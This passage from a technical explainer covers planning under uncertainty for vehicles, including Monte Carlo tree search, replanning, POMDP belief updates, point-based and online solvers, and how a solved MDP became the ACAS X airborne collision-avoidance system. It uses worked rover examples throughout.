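Once the simulator is built, sparse sampling does all its computation on board, starting again for each new action. The amount of computation does not depend on the number of states, but the chosen action is not guaranteed to be exactly optimal, and for long horizons the computation would take too long to finish in practice.

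### Monte Carlo tree search

Sparse sampling spends as much effort on terrible actions as on good ones. Monte Carlo tree search builds its tree unevenly, one simulated run at a time:

1. Starting from the present state, it chooses actions by a formula and draws their outcomes from the simulator, for as long as it stays inside the tree.
2. When it reaches a state outside the tree, it adds that state.
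3. It estimates the new state's value, often by playing on to the end with some simple policy.
4. It adds the run's total reward to the average of every action it took on the way.

When time runs out, the planner takes the action with the highest average. It can therefore stop at any moment and still have an answer, which suits a vehicle that has to act ten times a second.

The best-known formula comes from Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, published in 2006. They treated each state in the tree as a row of slot machines, where a gambler must divide his coins between the machine that has paid best so far and others that he has hardly tried. Their algorithm, UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), chooses the action with the highest score

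Q̂(s, a) + c √( ln N(s) / N(s, a) ),

where Q̂(s, a) is the average total after taking a in s, N(s) is the number of visits to s, and N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried a there. The second term is a bonus for actions that the search has tried seldom, and the constant c sets its size.

Suppose the search has made twelve runs from the rover's Base. Ten took the sand, of which eight scored 9 and the other two scored 6 and 2, for an average of 8. Two took the rock and scored 7 each. With c = 2, the scores are

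- sand: 8 + 2 √(ln 12 / 10) = 9.00
- rock: 7 + 2 √(ln 12 / 2) = 9.23.

The search tries rock again, although its average is lower. The run scores another 7, and the bonus for rock shrinks. The scores are now 9.01 for sand and 8.85 for rock, so the next run tries sand.

Kocsis and Szepesvári tested UCT on random game trees, including trees twenty moves deep with two choices at each turn. UCT found the right move after about as many steps as alpha-beta, the classic algorithm of chess programs, while sampling moves uniformly kept giving wrong answers at a significant rate. They also offered a proof that the probability of choosing a wrong action falls to zero as the number of runs grows. Shah and colleagues later found a gap in that proof. They replaced the logarithm in the bonus with a power of the number of visits and proved that this version converges when actions have predictable results.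 *Polynomial Regret Concentration of UCB for Non-Deterministic State Transitions* (2025) extends such guarantees to actions with random results.

Tran, Mai and colleagues (2026) prove in *Graph-Based Stochastic Power-UCT* that, for a fixed horizon, the error in the estimated value of the current state shrinks in proportion to 1/√n after n runs, so halving the error takes four times as many runs. Their method also saves work by merging branches that reach the same state after the same number of steps, as "left then up" and "up then left" do on a grid. It does not merge branches that reach a state after different numbers of steps, because the state's value can depend on how many actions are left, as it does for the rover's Base.

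A search that is guaranteed to converge in the limit can still take a very long time to do so. Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, study a chain of D decisions at which the planner can either stop or continue. Stopping at the first decision earns 1 − 1/D, each later stop earns 1/D less, and reaching the end earns 1. Early rewards favor stopping, so the search tries continuing less and less often, and this effect compounds from one decision to the next. For a chain of 25 decisions, a variant of UCT needs more than 10¹⁰⁰ runs before it first reaches the end, while an exhaustive search of a binary tree that deep takes about 34 million steps. Coquelin and Munos had identified the weakness in 2007, in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*. The mistake loses little reward on this chain, since stopping at once earns 0.96 instead of 1, but an engineer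 can't use the proof of convergence to decide how long to let the search run.

For vehicles, rare outcomes are probably the more serious problem. If the search has tried force five times from Stuck, there is a 59% probability that none of those runs wrecked the rover. In that case the search estimates the value of force at about −1 + 7.75 = 6.75, well above the 3.75 for gentle, and if it stops there it picks the wrong action. More runs would correct this, but a search of a thousand runs will miss a one-in-a-million disaster 99.9% of the time, whereas value iteration weights the disaster by its probability in every sweep. Like sparse sampling, tree search needs little preparation and runs on board. Its guarantee holds only in the limit of infinitely many runs, which a planner with a tenth of a second to search does not come close to reaching.

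### Deterministic planning and replanning

One approach is to ignore the probabilities and assume that each action has one predictable result. The planner finds a good sequence of actions with a fast conventional algorithm, follows it until something unexpected happens, and then plans again from its current state. FF-Replan, a program that works this way, won the first international competition for probabilistic planners in 2004, to general surprise. In many problems, the only consequence of a failed action is having to try again, so replanning is enough.

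The rover example shows how replanning can fail. A replanner that assumes every manoeuvre succeeds values the sand at 9 and the rock at 7, so it correctly crosses the sand. If the rover gets stuck, the replanner values force at −1 + 9 = 8 and gentle at −2 + 9 = 7, and chooses force because it saves a day. An MDP planner includes the one-in-ten probability that force wrecks the rover, so it values gentle at 3.75 and force at 0.975, and chooses gentle. The replanner makes the same mistake every time the rover gets stuck and loses about one rover in 41, while the optimal policy never loses any. Replanning can't help once the rover is wrecked, because no plan can recover it.

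The min-min relaxation uses the same optimistic model. Heuristic search treats the resulting values as upper limits and corrects them, while the replanner acts on them directly. *Probabilistic Temporal Planning*, a tutorial by Mausam, Smith and Thiébaux built around a planetary rover, lists four problems with replanning: dead ends, demand on the processor, safety and lost opportunities. Schmalz's *Probabilistic Replanning with Guarantees* adds that current replanners don't guarantee that the plan is optimal or that it will reach the goal.

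Budd classes model predictive control, a standard method in control engineering, as replanning. The controller typically plans a fixed number of steps ahead, carries out the first step and plans again, whether or not anything surprising has happened. It usually works with continuous quantities such as speed and steering angle, and it can include limits on them in the plan. This works well for keeping a car in its lane, because a gust of wind moves the car a few centimetres and the next plan corrects for it. Planning more often would not save the rover, though, because the damage happens within a single action. A short horizon adds another danger, because the controller doesn't account for a trap that lies beyond it.

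### Learned values, policies and models

Reinforcement learning can serve as an approximate way of solving an MDP, even when a model or simulator is available. One classic method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of what each action is worth. After taking a in s, receiving reward r and arriving in s′, the software moves its estimate part of the way towards what it has just observed:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ],

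where α is a small step size. Suppose the rover's estimate for force is 5 and α is 0.1. If a simulated attempt wrecks the rover, the new estimate is 5 + 0.1 × (−51 − 5) = −0.6. This is Bellman's equation again, with one random outcome in place of the average over all of them.

A table of such estimates is at least as large as the one in value iteration. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, which takes a description of the state and returns the estimates. A network with a million weights occupies about 4 megabytes, compared with 80 gigabytes for the two-car table, and it gives estimates even for states that never came up in training. Other methods train a network to output the action directly, so that the network is the policy. Nearly all the computation happens before operation, usually in a simulator, and the vehicle's computer only has to run the network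 once for each decision.

Q-learning with a table converges to the right values if it keeps trying every action in every state and reduces α at a suitable rate. This guarantee generally doesn't hold when a network replaces the table. The contraction argument for value iteration depends on setting each table entry separately, but changing a network's weights to correct the value of one state also changes the values of others, and can make them less accurate. Engineers can test how well the trained network performs, but they normally have no bound on how far it is from the optimum in any particular state.

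Combining a network with tree search recovers some of what was lost, because the search can check the network's suggestions. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, does this. One output of its network estimates the value of new states, which replaces playing on to the end. Another gives each action a weight P(s, a), and the search chooses the action with the highest

Q̂(s, a) + c P(s, a) √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)).

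If the network gives the sand a weight of 0.9 and the rock 0.1, then after the same twelve runs from Base, again with c = 2, the sand scores 8.57 and the rock 7.23. The search therefore stays with the sand, whereas plain UCT went back to the rock. Good weights save a great many runs, but bad ones can keep the search from finding the best action for a long time. Equal weights don't remove the worst case either. Orseau and Munos calculate that with equal weights this formula needs more than 10²⁰⁰ runs on a chain of twenty decisions.

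The transition model can be learned too. Gammelli and colleagues, in their October 2026 textbook, describe "world models", which learn from images and video, often on the scale of the internet, to predict how the surroundings will change. A planner can then search through the predicted futures. They also describe vision-language-action models, which go directly from camera images and instructions to actions. They place present-day robots on a range from hand-built models to fully learned systems, often with a mixture of the two. Even a perfect planner can choose badly if its learned model is wrong. If the training data contain twenty uses of force, there is a 12% probability that the rover survived all of them. The model may then treat force as safe, and further search will not reveal the danger because the model does not include it.

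Learning can also have a smaller role. Budd used deep reinforcement learning to decide how a robot should spend its planning time, such as how long to compute before setting off, while a conventional planner chose the route. In environments designed to test this, the learned rule did significantly better than fixed planning schedules.

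## What if the vehicle cannot observe its true state?

All the planners described so far use the vehicle's true state, which a real vehicle often cannot observe. A rover may have its exact position but no information about how firm the ground ahead is. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP in which the planner cannot observe the state directly. Instead, it receives observations that depend on the state but may be imprecise or wrong.

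The rover's problem becomes a POMDP if the sand is either firm or soft, with equal probability, and the rover cannot observe which. The sand never changes. The probability of getting trapped at each crossing, previously 0.2, is now 0.1 on firm sand and 0.6 on soft sand. All the other numbers stay the same. If the rover knew the sand was firm, it should keep trying to cross until it succeeds, which is worth 8.44. If it knew the sand was soft, it should take the rock, which is worth 7, because trying to cross until it succeeds would be worth only 1.5.

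The rock is still worth 7 to a rover that cannot observe its true state. The rover could also try the sand once and switch to the rock if it gets stuck. The chance of getting stuck is 0.35, and freeing itself gently takes 4 days on average, so this plan is worth 0.65 × 9 + 0.35 × (−1 − 4 + 7) = 6.55, which is less than the 7 from the rock.

Suppose the rover also has an instrument that reveals the type of sand with certainty, but using it takes half a day, which deducts 0.5 points. Half the time the rover goes on to earn 8.44 points and half the time 7, so looking first is worth 7.72 − 0.5 = 7.22 points, compared with 7 without looking. The best first action is therefore to use the instrument, even though this doesn't move the rover. The information is worth 7.72 − 7 = 0.72 points, so looking first is better whenever it deducts less than that.

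### Keeping track of a belief

A POMDP has the states, actions, transition model and rewards of an MDP, plus a set of observations and a function O(o | s′, a), the probability of observing o after taking action a and arriving in s′. The simplest policy chooses each action from the latest observation alone. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes a robot in an office building that, under such a policy, makes the same move at every junction that looks the same. The robot can go round in circles, and choosing moves at random sometimes helps it escape.

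Remembering past actions and observations works better. The planner can condense them into a belief b, which gives each state s a probability b(s). A single best guess is not enough because it leaves out the planner's uncertainty. If the office robot is almost sure that it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth floor or the seventh, it should probably go and read a sign, but a planner that had settled on the fourth floor would have no reason to send it there.

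After each action and observation, the planner updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

P(s′ | o, a, b) = P(o | s′, a, b) P(s′ | a, b) / P(o | a, b).

Given the new state s′, the old belief tells nothing more about the observation, so the first factor is just O(o | s′, a). The second is the probability of arriving in s′, averaged over the states the vehicle may have started from. The new belief is therefore

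b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | b, a),

where the sum runs over the old states s and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Kaelbling and colleagues describe a robot in a corridor of four cells with a goal in the third. The other three cells look identical, and the robot is equally likely to start in any of them. When it tries to move east, it succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise moves west; a wall at either end keeps it where it is. After one attempt, but before the robot observes anything, the probabilities for the four cells are 0.067, 0.3, 0.333 and 0.3. It then does not see the goal, which rules out the third cell. Dividing the remaining probabilities by their total gives 0.1, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After the robot tries to move east a second time and again does not see the goal, the probability of the last cell rises to 0.736.

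The rover can treat getting stuck as an observation about the sand. Soft and firm sand are equally likely at first, and the rover gets stuck with probability 0.6 in soft sand and 0.1 in firm sand. After one failure, the probability of soft sand rises from 0.5 to (0.5 × 0.6)/(0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.3/0.35 ≈ 0.86, which is why the rover should switch to the rock.

The update can also be used to value an imperfect instrument. If the instrument is right only 85% of the time, a report of "firm" leaves a 0.15 probability of soft sand. Crossing then has an expected value of 7.78, and after a report of "soft" the rover takes the rock for 7. The average is 7.39, only 0.39 more than the rover gets by taking the rock straight away. Using the instrument subtracts 0.5, so the rover should ignore it and take the rock. The instrument would have to be right about 91% of the time to make up for that deduction.

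### Beliefs as states

Two rovers with the same belief face the same future, whatever they went through to reach it, because the belief already contains everything in their histories that bears on the present state. Beliefs therefore have the Markov property, and a POMDP is an ordinary MDP whose states are beliefs. Its Bellman equation is

V\*(b) = maxₐ { Σ b(s) R(s, a) + γ Σ P(o | b, a) V\*(b′) },

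where R(s, a) is the average immediate reward for taking a in s, the first sum runs over states and the second over observations, each of which leads to its own updated belief b′. Nothing in the equation singles out actions that gather information. The look earns its place because it leads to beliefs with higher values, just as driving towards the Goal does.

A planner that works from beliefs is rewarded for believing that it is in a good state. Kaelbling and colleagues defend this by arguing that, if the model is correct, the belief gives the true probabilities of the states, so the expected reward is correct too. If the model is wrong, that defence fails, and the planner can overestimate its reward because it is too optimistic about its state.

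There are infinitely many possible beliefs. The rover's belief is a single number, the probability of soft sand, but a belief over 1,000 states has 1,000 numbers. Even if each number had to be a multiple of one tenth, there would be about 3 × 10²³ different beliefs, far too many for value iteration on a grid of beliefs.

### Alpha vectors

The value function has a shape that makes exact solution possible, at least for small problems. Take any complete plan, including what to do after each observation. Its value depends on the true state, so it has one value for each state, and this list of values is the plan's alpha vector. The table gives four plans for the rover at Base, all of which use the gentle manoeuvre when it is Stuck:

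| Plan | Value if firm | Value if soft | Value at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| rock | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| sand once, then rock | 8.3 | 4.8 | 6.55 |
| sand until it works | 8.44 | 1.5 | 4.97 |
| look, then the better route | 7.94 | 6.5 | 7.22 |

If b is the probability of soft sand, the value of "sand once, then rock" is 8.3(1 − b) + 4.8b. Plotted against b, this is a straight line, as is the value of every other plan. At each belief the planner picks the highest line, so the best achievable value follows the upper edge of all the lines. With a finite number of steps there are finitely many plans, so the edge has finitely many straight pieces. It is also convex, meaning that it can bend upwards but never downwards, because wherever two lines cross, the one with the greater slope is higher to the right of the crossing (falling lines have negative slope). With more than two states, flat surfaces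 replace the lines, but the argument is the same.

The edge shows the best action for each probability of soft sand. The rover should cross without looking if the probability is below about 0.18, look if it is between 0.18 and 0.65, and take the rock if it is higher. When the probability is near 0 or 1, the rover is already sure enough that looking isn't worth half a point.

Because the value function is convex, free information never hurts a planner with a correct model. An observation can lead to several new beliefs, whose average is the old belief. Since a convex function only bends upwards, the average value at the new beliefs is at least the value at the old one.

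Value iteration for a POMDP builds longer plans out of shorter ones. A plan for t steps is a first action plus a (t − 1)-step plan for each possible observation. With three actions and two observations, there are 3 one-step plans, 3 × 3² = 27 two-step plans, 2,187 three-step plans and more than 14 million four-step plans. Most of them are not the best plan for any belief, so the planner can delete them before building the next set.

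Kaelbling and colleagues show how much this helps in a puzzle with two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a prize. Opening the tiger's door loses 100 points, and opening the other gains 10. Listening loses 1 point and identifies the right door 85% of the time. Only 5 of the 27 two-step plans are ever best, and all 5 begin by listening. With no deadline, the best plan under discounting is to listen until the tiger has been heard two more times on one side than on the other, then open the door on the side where it was heard less often. A robot could follow this plan by keeping a count, without tracking a belief. If listening is right only 65% of the time, the required difference rises to five.

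With an infinite horizon, the value function stays convex but may have infinitely many linear pieces, and for some problems no finite controller is optimal. A planner can still approximate the discounted value arbitrarily closely by using a long enough finite horizon. But the exact method that Kaelbling and colleagues proposed in 1998 became impractical beyond about fifteen states and fifteen observations.

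### How hard is it?

POMDPs remain hard to solve despite faster computers. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* proved in 1987 that finite-horizon POMDPs are PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the input, however long the computation takes. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and theorists expect them to be harder than NP-complete problems such as the travelling salesman problem. A fully observed MDP of the same size can be solved in polynomial time.

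The same paper showed that, in general, there is most likely no efficient program for carrying out an optimal policy on board, even if engineers have unlimited time to compute in advance. If the vehicle receives no observations at all, the problem drops to NP-complete, since a plan is then a fixed list of actions.

With an infinite horizon, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can correctly determine for every POMDP whether some policy's value exceeds a given threshold. This holds even with discounting. The optimal value can then be approximated to any accuracy, but an approximation can't settle cases where the optimal value exactly equals the threshold.

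*Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* shows that for several kinds of POMDP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a policy close to optimal unless complexity classes that theorists believe to be different are equal. For these problems, an engineer must choose between that guarantee and efficient computation.

These are worst-case results, so some POMDPs can still be easy to solve, like the rover's, which took a few lines of arithmetic. But nobody should expect a general solver that is always fast and always nearly optimal. Vehicle engineers have to find methods that suit their problem and then check how well the resulting policy works.

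### QMDP

The cheapest approximation is QMDP, which Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, introduced. It solves the ordinary MDP, as if the state were visible, and averages the action values over the belief:

Q(b, a) = Σ b(s) Q\*(s, a).

Most of the computation happens offline, and the vehicle only has to compute a weighted average of the Q\*(s, a) values on board. The method assumes that all uncertainty about the state will disappear after one step, because each Q\*(s, a) is the value of taking action a and then acting optimally with full knowledge of the state.

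Suppose the rover has no instrument but can pause for half a day, which reduces its reward by 0.5 and teaches it nothing. QMDP values the sand at (8.44 + 4.8)/2 = 6.62, the rock at 7 and the pause at (8.44 + 7)/2 − 0.5 = 7.22. The pause is valued as highly as a perfect look because QMDP assumes that the rover will know the type of sand afterwards. The rover therefore pauses, but its belief doesn't change, so pausing still has the highest value and the rover never sets off.

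QMDP assumes that the vehicle will learn its true state whatever it does, so it gives no extra value to actions that gather information. It does better when good observations keep arriving regardless of the vehicle's actions, as when an aircraft receives another's position every second. Aircraft and car planners have used it for this reason.

### Point-based solvers

Point-based solvers keep the alpha vectors but compute them only for a sample of beliefs. At each sampled belief, the solver finds the best plan it can build from the existing vectors and adds that plan's vector to the set. The number of vectors can't grow faster than the number of sampled points. *Point-based approximations for fast POMDP solving* gives the complexity of such an update as quadratic, compared with exponential for an exact one.

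Suppose the rover carries the perfect instrument and getting free counts as part of a crossing. The solver might start with the single plan "rock". At even odds, nothing improves on this plan, since looking and then taking the rock is worth only 6.5. When the sand is certain to be firm, "sand once, then rock" is better, so the solver adds that plan's vector to the set. When the solver returns to even odds, looking is worth 7.15, because the rover can now follow the new plan after a report of "firm". Further updates raise this value towards 7.22. The solver found the value of looking only because its sample included a belief that the rover can reach by looking.

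The choice of points therefore matters. *SARSOP* (Kurniawati, Hsu and Lee, 2008) concentrates on beliefs that the vehicle could reach from its starting belief by acting optimally. Nobody knows these in advance, so the algorithm keeps a lower and an upper bound on the value of each belief and uses the bounds to decide which beliefs to sample. It follows the action with the highest upper bound, and ignores an action once its upper bound falls below another action's lower bound.

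QMDP's overoptimistic figures are useful as upper bounds. Crossing the sand is worth at most 6.62, less than the 7 that the rock guarantees, so no optimal plan starts by crossing, and the solver can drop that whole branch. The useless pause has an initial bound of 7.22, so the first comparison doesn't rule it out. But pausing only returns the rover to a belief worth at most 7.22, so one more update lowers the pause's bound to 6.72 and rules it out too.

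Kurniawati and colleagues tested SARSOP on six simulated robot tasks against HSVI2, one of the fastest solvers of the time. In one task, an underwater vehicle must cross a map of 51 by 52 cells to reach gaps between rocks on the far side, but it can determine its position only along the top and bottom edges. The best policy takes it diagonally to an edge first. Planners that assume the position is always known often choose the wrong route, because under that assumption the vehicle gains nothing by going to an edge. The problem has 2,653 states, and SARSOP found a good policy in 72 seconds, a tenth of the time HSVI2 took. SARSOP was faster on five of the six tasks, the largest of which had 15,517 states and took an hour and a half. HSVI2 was faster on the sixth, in which a rover always knows its own position and only the value of the rocks around it is uncertain.

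Since SARSOP works offline, a vehicle can carry the finished vectors and pick an action with a few multiplications. If the model is right, the gap between the two bounds shows how far the policy may be from optimal at the starting belief, which is much more than QMDP offers. But a few thousand states is far fewer than the ten billion in the two-car example.

### Online solvers

For larger problems, planners apply Monte Carlo tree search to beliefs. The best-known method is POMCP, which Silver and Veness present in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*. It needs only a simulator, and it represents the belief as a collection of sampled states called particles. The rover might start with 1,000 particles, about 500 with firm sand and 500 with soft sand.

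Each simulated run starts from a particle drawn at random and chooses actions by the UCT formula. POMCP avoids QMDP's mistake because its tree branches on actions and observations, never on the hidden state. After a useless pause, runs with firm sand and runs with soft sand therefore reach the same node, where the search has to choose one action for both. After a look, they reach different nodes, and the search can choose a different action for each.

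To update the belief, POMCP runs randomly chosen particles through the simulator and keeps those whose simulated observation matches the real one. If the rover gets stuck, about 50 of the 500 firm particles and about 300 of the 500 soft ones match. The share of soft sand among the particles kept is 300/350 = 0.86, as Bayes' rule requires, and POMCP gets this result without explicit probabilities. It keeps sampling until it has a full set of particles again.

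Silver and Veness ran POMCP on a version of the game Battleship with about 10¹⁸ states and a partially observable Pac-Man with about 10⁵⁶, and reported high scores on both. They also gave a proof that POMCP's values converge to the optimal ones for finite horizons if the belief is exact, but it has the same gap as the original analysis of UCT.

A set of particles only approximates the belief. Suppose there is a one-in-10,000 chance of a hidden pit. A set of 1,000 particles will contain no pit 90% of the time, and later observations cannot add one, because the update only selects among states already in the set. Specialists call this particle deprivation. Silver and Veness counter it by adding random variations to existing particles, but that helps only if the variations produce a pit.

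DESPOT, another online solver, draws a fixed number of scenarios in advance and searches for the plan that does best across them. Each scenario consists of a starting state and the random numbers that determine every later outcome. The search tree contains every action but only the observations that occur in at least one scenario. With 5 actions, 100 observations and 4 steps, a full tree can have 62.5 billion leaves, while 500 scenarios give at most 312,500. A plan fitted to so few scenarios may do well on them by luck, so DESPOT subtracts a penalty for the plan's size, which favours simple plans unless a complicated one is clearly better. The penalty doesn't help with a disaster that is missing from all the scenarios.

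### Beliefs from camera images

All these methods must judge how likely an observation is in each state. With a camera, nobody can write down the probability of every possible image of a patch of sand. POMCP's matching test also fails, because a simulated image will almost never match the real one pixel for pixel.

Neural networks are good at the reverse question, how likely each state is given the image. Schäfers, Krale and colleagues (2026), in *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations*, turn this into a belief update. By Bayes' rule, the probability of image z in state s is P(s | z) P(z) / P(s). The factor P(z) is the same for every state, and so is P(s) if all states are equally likely beforehand. Both cancel, and if the camera is the only sensor the update becomes

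b′(s′) ∝ f(s′ | z) Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s),

where f(s′ | z) is the network's output. If the network gives the right probabilities, this equals the standard update.

The assumption of equal prior probabilities is easy to overlook. If 90% of the training images showed firm sand, a network might give "firm" a probability of 0.9 for a picture too blurred to show anything, and the formula would raise the rover's belief in firm sand from 0.5 to 0.9 without any evidence. Repeated pictures can also make the rover overconfident. Two images that each give 0.8 for "soft" raise the belief in soft sand from 0.5 to 0.94, but if both show the same patch in the same light, the second may repeat the first one's error.

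Schäfers and colleagues tested the method with HSVI, the point-based solver that HSVI2 improved on. In one task, a car crosses a junction using real photographs of traffic lights and an unreliable microphone that listens for ambulances. The method's average score was −3.57, compared with −3.32 for a planner told the colour of the light, −15.4 for one without a camera, and −6.35 for a deep reinforcement learning system trained directly on the images. A simpler method that uses the network's latest output as the whole belief scored slightly better, at −3.41. In another task, a robot on a grid recognises its position from pictures of flowers, and the network makes more mistakes. There the simpler method scored 45.1 and the full update 56.6, close to the 57.8 possible with perfect recognition. Remembering earlier observations helps when single images are unreliable. A version built on POMCP did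 no better at the junction than the planner without a camera, which Schäfers and colleagues attribute to a slow implementation.

In another test, random black and white dots corrupted the images. To protect the belief from bad outputs, two variants of the method estimate the network's uncertainty and either discard uncertain outputs or give them less weight. Results were mixed. On the flower grid, discarding uncertain outputs made matters worse, because a rough guess among a few flowers was still useful. At the junction, the network often gave wrong outputs with high confidence when the images were noisy, and no filter based on the network's own uncertainty can catch such errors.

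A confident error can take a long time to undo. Suppose the sand is soft, but a bad photograph leads the network to give "firm" a probability of 0.99. Each time the rover gets stuck, the odds of soft sand rise by a factor of six, from 1:99 to 6:99 and then to 36:99. With no other instrument, the rover would have to get stuck three times before its best plan was to take the rock.

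## How did a solved MDP become an aviation safety standard?

When two airliners come dangerously close, a computer on board tells the pilots to climb or descend. For more than thirty years these computers have followed rules that engineers wrote by hand. Regulators in the United States and Europe have approved a successor, ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X), which looks up its advice in a table computed by solving an MDP.

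### TCAS and its rules

The present system is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). Mid-air collisions in California killed 144 people in San Diego in 1978 and 82 in Cerritos in 1986. The US Congress then made TCAS compulsory for airliners from 1993. It acts in the last minute or so before a possible collision, after air traffic control and the pilots' lookout have failed to keep the aircraft apart. TCAS issues a "traffic advisory" to warn the pilots to look for the other aircraft. If the danger grows, it issues a "resolution advisory", which is an instruction to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed.

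*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes how TCAS chooses an advisory, which is an instruction to the pilot. TCAS extends both flight paths in straight lines and checks whether the time to closest approach and the miss distance are both small. If they are, it projects a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming that the pilot reacts after five seconds and then accelerates steadily. It picks the direction that gives more separation, then the gentlest advisory that gives enough separation. Many other rules handle sensor errors and determine when to strengthen or reverse an advisory.

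Modelling studies estimate that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft carries it, and about 62 if both do and their pilots obey. But it can fail when people don't behave as its rules assume. In 2002, over Überlingen, Germany, TCAS told one crew to climb and the other to descend. The first crew descended instead, because an air traffic controller had told them to, and the collision killed 71 people. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, write that TCAS could have prevented the collision by reversing the second crew's advisory to a climb, but its rules didn't allow a reversal in that situation. Engineers later added a rule to allow it.

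TCAS also gives too many unnecessary alerts. Two aircraft may legally pass 500 feet (150 metres) apart vertically if the pilots can see each other. In more than four years of US monitoring, such encounters accounted for 51% of resolution advisories, and approaches to parallel runways for another 12%. Frequent false alarms may be one reason pilots don't always obey. According to figures from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, cited by the aviation news service The Air Current, 65% of pilots comply with an instruction to climb and 70% with one to descend. Editing the rules to remove the false alarms proved difficult, because a small change to one rule could affect collision risk and alert rates in ways that were hard to predict.

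### Collision avoidance as an MDP

Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that had helped to develop TCAS, instead tried having a computer work out when to alert pilots. Its engineers gave the computer a description of how aircraft and pilots behave and how bad each outcome is.

The state has five variables: the height of the other aircraft (the "intruder") relative to one's own, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the previous advisory, and τ, the time until the two are horizontally close. The actions are the possible advisories, including no advisory.

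*Partially-Controlled Markov Decision Processes for Collision Avoidance Systems*, by Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, describes an early prototype. Its first advisory is to climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more. It can later raise the rate to 2,500, lower it again, reverse the direction or end the advisory. In its model, the pilot takes five seconds to respond to the first advisory and three seconds to respond to each later one. When there is no advisory, the pilot accelerates up or down at random, by amounts drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 feet per second squared. The intruding aircraft accelerates this way throughout. ACAS X uses a range of possible pilot delays instead of a fixed five seconds.

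The prototype's costs are:

| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
| Conflict | 1 |
| Reversing an advisory | 0.01 |
| Strengthening an advisory | 0.009 |
| Issuing an alert | 0.001 |
| Each second without an advisory | −0.0001 |

A conflict, which the industry calls a near mid-air collision, occurs when the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The last line is a small reward for staying silent, which encourages the system to end an advisory once the danger has passed. An advisory that lasts 20 seconds therefore lowers the total reward by 0.003, with 0.001 from the alert and 0.002 from lost rewards for silence. It is worth issuing only if it lowers the probability of a conflict by more than 0.003.

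These numbers are a choice, like the rover's 50-point penalty for being wrecked. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos solved the problem repeatedly with different penalties for an alert, from zero to one, and plotted how often the aircraft stayed safe against how often the system alerted. Designers can use the curve to find the highest alert penalty at which the system still meets a required level of safety.

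### Working backwards from the collision

The computer starts with τ = 0, when the aircraft are horizontally close. The cost there is 1 if their altitudes are within 100 feet of each other and 0 otherwise. It then works back one second at a time by value iteration. The method is the same as for a rover with a fixed number of actions left, except that it keeps the lowest expected cost instead of the highest expected reward. The prototype has 213,000 states for each value of τ, and working back 39 seconds took less than two minutes on one processor core.

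Those states leave out horizontal motion, which needs three more variables: the distance between the aircraft, their relative speed and its direction. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos used a grid with 730,000 combinations of these variables. A single model of both vertical and horizontal motion would have about 155 billion states, and its table would fill more than a terabyte.

They avoided this by assuming that vertical advisories do not change the horizontal paths. The horizontal motion then matters only because it determines when the aircraft will be close, and the computer can deal with it separately. One table gives the probability Dₖ that the aircraft will first come within 500 feet horizontally in k seconds. Another gives Jₖ, the expected cost of each advisory if they do. In flight, the system combines the two:

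expected cost of advisory a = Σ Dₖ(horizontal state) × Jₖ(vertical state, a),

with one more term for the chance that the aircraft won't come close within the 39 seconds. Both tables together take about 500 megabytes.

The result is approximate because each Jₖ assumes that the time of the encounter is known exactly. But using the whole distribution is better than using a single estimate of τ. In a million simulated encounters, the version with a single estimate issued 939,745 alerts and had one conflict, while the version with the full distribution issued 540,113 alerts and had two.

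### Choosing an advisory in flight

The aircraft's sensors provide noisy readings once a second. ACAS X turns them into a belief, stored as a set of weighted sample states, and uses QMDP to average the table's values over that belief.

Seventeen seconds into one simulated encounter, the prototype's expected costs were 0.00928 for a descent, 0.00972 for no advisory and 0.0113 for a climb, so it advised a descent. The intruder then began to descend faster. Three seconds after its first advisory, the prototype reversed it to a climb, and the aircraft passed 595 feet apart vertically. In the same encounter, TCAS advised a climb much earlier, reversed it to a descent nine seconds later, and then strengthened the descent advisory. The aircraft passed 44 feet apart vertically and 342 feet apart horizontally, which counts as a near mid-air collision.

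The designers of ACAS X found some requirements hard to express in the MDP, so the system adds further costs to the table's values in flight. Some discourage descents near the ground, and others keep two equipped aircraft from choosing the same direction. The aircraft with the lower transponder address chooses first and sends a message such as "Do Not Climb", and the other adds a large cost to every advisory that would break this instruction. If there are several intruders, ACAS X looks up the cost of each advisory against each intruder and picks the advisory whose highest cost is lowest. Because these additions come after the optimisation, the proof that the table's policy is optimal for the model doesn't cover them, and only testing can show how well they work.

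### When the best advice is to say nothing

The prototype never issues a first alert in the last five seconds before a possible collision. The pilot needs five seconds to react and about three more to reach a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute. If both aircraft are level at the same height, an advisory issued 20 seconds ahead moves the pilot's aircraft about 340 feet, one issued 10 seconds ahead moves it about 85 feet, and one issued 5 seconds ahead doesn't move it at all. An alert that late incurs a penalty without any benefit, so the optimal policy doesn't issue one.

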